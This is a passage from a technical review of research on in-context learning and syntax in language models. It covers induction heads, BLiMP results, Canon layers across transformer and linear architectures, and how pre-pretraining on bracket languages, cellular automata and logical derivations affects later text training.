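*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* finds that some function vector heads in three Pythia models respond strongly to the examples but work against the correct answer.

How much a model depends on induction heads also varies with its design. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary model of 3 billion parameters with two alternatives trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The researchers "grew" one from few layers by repeatedly duplicating some of them during training. The other was "looped", applying one block of layers twice. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores harmed few-shot performance and the prediction of later tokens more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. Function vector heads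 remained important in all three.

### Grammar in models trained on text

Allen-Zhu and Li could check every string against a grammar they had written, and their networks matched the easier cfg3 grammars almost exactly. Nobody has a complete grammar of English, so researchers usually test language models on selected constructions. BLiMP, a common benchmark, consists of sentence pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

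*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformers. On BLiMP, the best model matched or exceeded human accuracy in seven of 11 categories. The median model scored above 85% on every type of agreement, such as between "girls" and "themselves". It scored below 75% on several phenomena that also involve meaning, including quantifiers and the rules for which noun a pronoun can refer to.

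Results from outside the benchmark are more varied. Graichen and colleagues analysed 1,557 accuracy scores in 113 languages. Accuracy was about seven percentage points higher for each step up a scale of how much digital data and software a language has. Models did better than average on word classes and agreement but worse on hierarchical structure, the property that the cfg3 grammars isolate. The hierarchical structure category combines many different tests, so its lower score doesn't identify a particular weakness.

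These results are consistent with transformers learning a good deal of syntax from text, but they provide little evidence about the algorithm the models use. Only 19% of the studies intervened on a model's internals. In one of these, Ferrando and Costa-Jussà located the parts of a 2-billion-parameter model that make verbs agree with their subjects. They shifted the model's activations for Spanish sentences towards those for English ones, which changed whether it predicted a singular or plural verb. This is causal evidence for one grammatical rule. The evidence for dynamic programming in the cfg3 networks is correlational, so neither set of studies yet shows that language models parse text in that way.

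The studies also focus on different architectures. BERT and its variants, which read a sentence in both directions, account for 58% of the results in the review, while most synthetic experiments use decoder-only models. This matters because the bidirectional network that Allen-Zhu and Li tested on cfg3f represented the largest constituents less clearly than the GPT-2 networks did. Bidirectional models still tend to score higher on BLiMP, but its sentences are short, so a model can rarely gain from tracking structure over hundreds of tokens.

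### Artificial tasks for comparing architectures

Researchers also use artificial tasks to choose between network designs before paying for large training runs. In 2023, Simran Arora and colleagues found that associative recall, the ability to retrieve something mentioned earlier, accounted for most of the gap in text prediction between attention models and several convolution-based alternatives. They then designed an artificial recall task to compare such models.

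Allen-Zhu considers recall too easy for this purpose, since small, shallow models can solve it. His five tasks require several steps, which the model must carry out without writing them down:

- In Depo, the model reads a shuffled list of links between items and must name the item that is, for example, eight links after a given one.
- In Brevo, it reads which items depend on which others and must list everything that a given item depends on, in a valid order.
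- In Capo, it has to store invented biographies.
- In Mano, it evaluates arithmetic expressions modulo 23. For (5 × 6) + (4 − 9), which is 25, the answer is 2. The model must have memorised the results of single operations and then combine them.
- In Lano, it generates strings from cfg3f and two grammars with longer strings.

Allen-Zhu used these tasks to develop Canon layers, which give each position direct access to the three before it. If $h_t$ is the vector at position $t$, the layer computes

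$$h'_t=h_t+\sum_{i=0}^{3}w_i\odot h_{t-i},$$

where the $w$'s are learned vectors and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The smeared keys of Olsson and colleagues were a simpler version of this idea, since they mixed the keys of two neighbouring positions. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, Canon layers add less than 0.01% to the parameter count, although a basic implementation slows training by about 13%.

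A 12-layer transformer with rotary encoding and no Canon layers answered almost no four-link Depo questions correctly. With Canon layers, it answered more than half of the eight-link questions correctly. Canon layers can replace the previous-token head, but that saves at most one attention layer, which is too little to explain such a large gain. In some runs, the two designs learned single links equally fast and differed only on longer chains. Allen-Zhu concludes that Canon layers speed up learning by giving the training signal a short path to earlier tokens. He expects that the ordinary transformer could catch up with enough training.

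He also compared transformers with three "linear" models, which compress previous tokens into a fixed-size summary instead of attending to all of them. Gated linear attention (GLA) was the weakest in the first comparison. The other two, Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet (GDN), already contain a component similar to a Canon layer. When Allen-Zhu removed it from Mamba2, its performance fell to about GLA's level. For a fairer comparison, he then added Canon layers to every design.

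| Task | Ranking with Canon layers |
|---|---|
| Depo | Transformers handle 2 to 4 times as many links as the linear models |
| Brevo | GDN equals or beats transformers and GLA; Mamba2 is last |
| Capo | Linear models store about 40% more than transformers |
| Mano | GLA is last; the others are about equal |
| Lano | A transformer with reduced rotary encoding is first; the others are about equal |

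### Whether the rankings held on text

To check these rankings, Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text. Several results matched those from the artificial tasks. Canon layers raised a transformer without positional encoding to the level of one with rotary encoding, and GLA to the level of GDN. Removing Mamba2's built-in component again reduced it to GLA's level. The linear models were worse than transformers at retrieving facts from a passage, even when the passage had fewer than 500 tokens. Because the linear models' summaries can hold more than enough information for a passage that short, Allen-Zhu attributes the problem to errors in storing and retrieving information.

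The largest difference between the models was in how many links they could follow, but the text results at this scale neither confirm nor contradict that Depo ranking. In a two-step test, Allen-Zhu gave the models the birth years of three people and told them that three others were each born in the same year as one of the first three. He then asked for the birth year of one of the second three. All the models scored between 30% and 36%, about what they would get by guessing among the three years.

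Other differences were too small to distinguish from random variation between runs, which reached 9 percentage points on one retrieval test. Transformers with rotary encoding did about equally well with and without Canon layers, despite the large gap on Depo. Removing GDN's built-in component severely damaged its performance on Mano and Lano but made hardly any difference on text. Allen-Zhu reports that the advantage of Canon layers in transformers became clear in his larger runs, with 1 to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens, though he was again testing his own predictions.

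Another group, Kapl and colleagues, compared grown and looped models with an ordinary transformer. On RegBench, an artificial benchmark in which a model must infer an unfamiliar formal language from examples, both predicted the next symbol more accurately than the ordinary model. On text, both also gained more from additional context. The grown model's loss was lower than the ordinary model's after about 1,000 tokens, but the looped model's loss remained higher throughout. The looped model's internal vectors on RegBench were twice as long as those of the other two, which may account for some of its advantage, but on text it had fewer distinct layers than the ordinary model, 28 instead of 36.

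## Training on artificial data first and on text second

Pretraining is the main phase of a language model's training, in which it learns from ordinary text. In pre-pretraining, researchers first train the network briefly on artificial data, then start pretraining from the resulting weights instead of random ones. Such experiments can test whether the network uses the same mechanisms for artificial and natural data. If a network learns English faster after training on brackets, it has probably learned something from the brackets that is also useful for English.

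Training on artificial data first could help a model learn text because it builds a circuit that both tasks need, such as an induction head. The cause could also be much less specific. For example, any kind of training might bring the weights to a better size, and researchers need controls to rule this out.

### What a fair comparison needs

A network trained on artificial data before text gets more training steps than one trained only on text, so researchers compare it with a network that spends the same number of extra steps on text. They can also compare it with a network first trained on random sequences, which contain no rule to learn. If random sequences helped as much as bracket sequences, the structure of the brackets would be irrelevant.

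These experiments also need several random seeds, because the gains are often only one or two points on benchmarks, no more than the random variation Allen-Zhu found between runs. Training settings can also bias the result, because the best learning rate may depend on what the network has already learned. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) searched for the best settings separately for each method they compared.

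### Brackets that may cross

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) got their best results with k-Shuffle Dyck, an artificial language with *k* types of bracket. Every opening bracket must have a later closing bracket of the same type, but pairs may cross, so ( [ ) ] is valid, unlike in an ordinary Dyck language. Some constructions in natural languages have similar crossing links. In Swiss German, for example, a series of nouns can come before their verbs, with both in the same order.

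At most steps, the generator opens a bracket of a random type with probability 1/2. Otherwise it picks one of the open types at random and closes a bracket of that type. With 64 types, after `( [ {` each of the three closing brackets has probability 1/6, and each of the 64 opening brackets has probability 1/128. A model can work out these probabilities by counting how many brackets of each type are open, so it doesn't need a stack.

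Hu and colleagues expected the most useful languages to have both hierarchical structure and rules that transformers can learn well enough to handle strings longer than those in training. They judged the second property by whether a language can be expressed in C-RASP, a restricted programming language based on counting. C-RASP can express k-Shuffle Dyck, but not ordinary Dyck with two or more bracket types or the copy language, in which every string is a sequence written twice.

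They tested this on a model with 160 million parameters, trained on about 665 million tokens of web text. They measured the model's loss on text, its accuracy on BLiMP's pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and how well it could repeat something from earlier in a passage. Each passage in this retrieval test contains a list of nouns, then a few sentences, then the same list again, and a lower loss means better retrieval.

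| First phase | Loss on text | BLiMP accuracy | Retrieval loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | 71.0% | 3.393 |
| Extra text | 3.754 | 71.0% | 3.354 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | 3.741 | 71.8% | 3.297 |
| Ordinary Dyck, 64 types | 3.743 | 71.9% | 3.338 |
| Copy language | 3.792 | 71.4% | 3.341 |
| Random integers | 3.798 | 71.2% | 3.409 |

Random sequences made the loss worse, so not every first phase helps. The advantage of k-Shuffle Dyck over extra text is only 0.013 nats, about the same as the standard deviation between runs. Hu and colleagues tried four lengths of training on k-Shuffle Dyck. The shortest, 500 steps, worked best, and longer training on brackets made the later loss on text worse.

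They also generated strings that matched the frequencies of single brackets, pairs or triples in k-Shuffle Dyck but ignored its rule. These strings helped less than k-Shuffle Dyck itself, though the difference shrank as the matched sequences got longer. The benefit therefore depends on more than which brackets tend to occur next to each other.

To find out whether the network reuses what it learned, Hu and colleagues searched for the half of its attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. After training the network on text, they kept only these heads and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average. The network did worse than with all its heads, but better on text and on BLiMP than with a random half or the half that mattered less for brackets. This is causal evidence that heads important for brackets remain important for English, including its syntax, but it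 doesn't show that they perform the same function in both.

In a larger test, a model with a billion parameters trained on 1.63 billion tokens of text. When the same model was trained first on k-Shuffle Dyck, it reached the same loss with 33% fewer tokens, 1.10 billion in total, of which only about 30 million were brackets.

### Automata and logical derivations

Lee and colleagues used neural cellular automata to generate data without a grammar. The rule in each automaton is a small neural network that chooses each cell's next state from the states of the cell and its eight neighbours. They used grids of 12 by 12 cells with ten states, and gave every training sequence a new network with random weights, so the language model can't memorise one rule and has to infer each rule from the earlier grids, as in the cellular automata of Kazemian and colleagues. They discarded sequences that a standard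 compression program could shrink to half their size or less, because these were too predictable.

Training first on 164 million automaton tokens improved models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters. On one collection of web text, the final perplexity was 13.82, compared with 14.66 without a first phase, 14.36 after ordinary nested brackets and 14.69 after extra web text. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, so the drop from 14.66 to 13.82 means the loss fell by about 0.06 nats. Even a first phase of 1.6 billion text tokens, almost ten times as many, helped less than the automaton tokens. In the longest run, which trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 98 billion tokens of text, the automaton phase lowered the final perplexity by about 6%.

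Lee and colleagues also reset parts of the network to random values between the two phases. Resetting the attention weights removed the most benefit. Keeping the feed-forward weights slightly worsened results on web text and made little difference on code. This suggests that the network benefited mainly from learning how to move information between positions.

After the automaton phase, the models had 22 times as many heads with notable prefix-matching scores as models with random weights, averaged over four seeds. Prefix matching is one of the two tests for an induction head. But models with random weights should have very few such heads, and models trained on text develop them too. Training on automata can therefore produce prefix-matching heads, but this comparison does not show whether the models have more of them than text-only models after the text phase, or whether these heads cause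 the lower perplexity.

*Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) uses logical derivations. Its generator starts from a conclusion and works backwards using 247 types of inference. To derive Q, for instance, it can use the premises "P implies Q" and "P", then derive each of those from further premises. The model receives the premises, the goal and the steps so far, and must write the next step.

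A model with 254 million parameters trained on 2.5 billion tokens of derivations and then on more than 100 billion tokens of text. Its final perplexity was 11.07, the same as that of a model that started with a mixture of bracket languages, and only 1% below the 11.18 of a model trained on text alone. The differences were larger on 17 tests of skills such as reading comprehension and changing word forms, where average accuracy was 87.4% after derivations, 80.3% after brackets and 77.3% with text alone. The model that started with derivations also reached 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text.

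The choice of tests may have exaggerated this advantage. The researchers kept only tasks on which at least one pre-pretrained model reached 80% accuracy, so they would have excluded any task on which only the text-trained model did well. Their main comparison also lacks a model trained on an extra 2.5 billion tokens of text instead. That many tokens could hardly explain a saving of 36 billion, but without this control it's harder to tell how much the logic itself contributes.

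### Larger models and mixed text

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive test in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained models with 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens from each of four text collections. One collection contains only web pages, and the others add different amounts of code, mathematics and academic writing. Before this, the models either trained for 500 steps on k-Shuffle Dyck or extra text, or had no earlier training.

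The three sizes and four collections give 12 settings. In each, the researchers compared the models with and without the bracket phase at six copies saved in the second half of training, then averaged the differences. They call a gain stable if it is larger than its standard deviation across those copies.

| Measure | Settings with a gain | Settings with a stable gain |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten general benchmarks | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
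| BLiMP | 9 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Retrieval | 12 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The general benchmarks cover reading comprehension, science questions, common sense and predicting the last word of a passage. Training on brackets raised the average score by 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. Training on extra text for the same number of steps changed it by −0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 points, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gains.

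The benefit also lasted through longer training. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from two of the collections, and a 7-billion-parameter model on 75.5 billion tokens from one. The bracket phase helped in all 14 comparisons. The gain averaged 0.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.3 for the smaller model on the same text. The larger model had seen fewer tokens per parameter, and its gain was largest at the last measurement, so size alone may not explain its smaller average gain.

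In one of these longer runs, the model with a bracket phase scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the model without one scored 62.0 after 84 billion. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the bracket phase, which used about one billion tokens, saved at least 21 billion. That estimate is fragile, because benchmark scores rise so slowly at this stage that a small difference corresponds to many tokens. In shorter runs of the same model without brackets, changing the seed moved the average score by up to 0.5 points.

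Training on brackets first still helped when the text contained more mathematics. When the researchers raised the share of mathematics in one collection from 1.3% to 17%, the gain from the brackets was 2.0 points instead of 1.9. When they removed all the web text, leaving only code and mathematics, the gain fell to 0.2 points. OLMo3, one of the four collections, contains plenty of web text, but it showed no gain at 3 billion parameters and a loss of 0.5 points at 1 billion. The researchers can't explain this result.

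Most settings had only one run. "Stable" refers to variation within a run, which can be much smaller than variation between runs. The researchers ran one setting, a 3-billion-parameter model on the Marin collection, with three seeds, and the gains on the general benchmarks were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points.

Yamaguchi and colleagues reproduced the benefit of both the brackets and the automata, which other groups had devised. At 3 billion parameters, the average gains were 1.3 points for the brackets and 1.2 for the automata. It is therefore fairly well established that pre-pretraining can help, at least for models of this size. Researchers agree much less about why it helps.

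### The case for grammar

Hu and colleagues suggest that training on brackets gives a network representations suited to hierarchical structure, which it then uses for the grammar of natural language. Their best evidence is that the network, once trained on text, still uses the attention heads that mattered for brackets. When they kept only those heads, accuracy fell more on word forms than on syntax and meaning, as one would expect if the heads mainly track sentence structure.

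The original experiment already provided clearer evidence of an improvement in retrieval than in grammar. Accuracy on BLiMP, which tests grammar, rose from 71.0% to 71.8% after training on k-Shuffle Dyck, but the standard deviations between runs were 1.1 and 0.7 points. The improvement in retrieval was many times larger than the variation between runs.

Yamaguchi and colleagues found even less evidence of a grammatical benefit. The only stable gain on BLiMP, 4.1 points, came in the setting where the general benchmarks fell by 0.5 points. BLiMP accuracy fell by 0.6 points on web text at 500 million parameters, one of the settings closest to the original experiments. Automata, which have no nested structure, helped about as much as brackets. In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, all four models reached about 80% on BLiMP early in training and then barely improved, regardless of their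 first phase.

BLiMP is also a noisy measure, so the lack of stable gains doesn't prove that a bracket phase has no effect on grammar. In half of the 12 settings, the result at the final step had the opposite sign from the average over six steps. At the end of one of the 100-billion-token runs, the model with a bracket phase scored 15.5 points lower on BLiMP but 1.6 points higher on the general benchmarks. Such a large drop is hard to interpret from one saved copy of one run.

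### The case for retrieval

Yamaguchi and colleagues propose that a useful first phase teaches a network to find specific information far back in its input. Retrieval improved on average in all 12 settings, and the gains on general benchmarks were largest where the answer depends on an earlier passage. They also compared four artificial tasks in networks with 3 billion parameters. Crossing brackets, automata and a bracket language with extra markers improved both retrieval and the general benchmarks.

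The fourth task, Set, made both worse, and the general benchmarks fell by an average of 7.2 points. In Set, the model reads a list such as 1 2 2 and writes it without duplicates, as 1 2. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, the other three tasks require finding a particular earlier position, while Set requires only a record of which tokens have appeared.

This distinction doesn't fit the tasks well. In k-Shuffle Dyck, the probability of each closing bracket depends only on which types are open, so a model can predict perfectly by keeping counts, without finding any particular opening bracket. Set requires the model to write the numbers in order of first appearance, so it has to find its place in the list. Set may have done harm for another reason. If its lists are random, for example, much of each sequence is unpredictable, and Hu and colleagues found that random sequences make later training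 worse.

The copy language is another problem for the retrieval explanation. Repeating a sequence is almost purely retrieval, and training on it improved the retrieval scores of Hu and colleagues' models but didn't lower their loss on text. Learning to retrieve is therefore not enough by itself to lower that loss, at least in a model of 160 million parameters.

The sizes of the gains in retrieval and on the general benchmarks don't match closely either. Calculated from the averages that Yamaguchi and colleagues report for the 12 settings, the correlation between them is only about 0.2. The correlation between the gains in retrieval and on BLiMP is about −0.3, and with so few settings neither figure is clearly different from zero. The largest improvement in retrieval came from extra text, on the OLMo3 collection at 3 billion parameters, where the general benchmarks rose by only about 0.3 points.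 In the setting with three seeds, retrieval became slightly worse with one seed, but the general benchmarks still improved by 1.9 points.

The retrieval test also measures more than retrieval. Both groups averaged the loss over the whole passage, including the sentences around the list and the first copy of the list, which the model can't retrieve. A model that is better at predicting English will get a lower loss on those parts. Comparing the loss on the second copy alone with the loss on the first would measure retrieval more accurately.

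Retrieval still explains the results better than grammar does, because it improved more consistently and because most of the benefit from automata came from attention. But a head start on induction heads is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since these heads form early in training on text anyway and the benefit remained after 100 billion tokens. Researchers could test the retrieval explanation by training models on several seeds, with and without a first phase on artificial data, and then ablating the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in both. If the benefit comes from those heads, most of the difference between the models should disappear.
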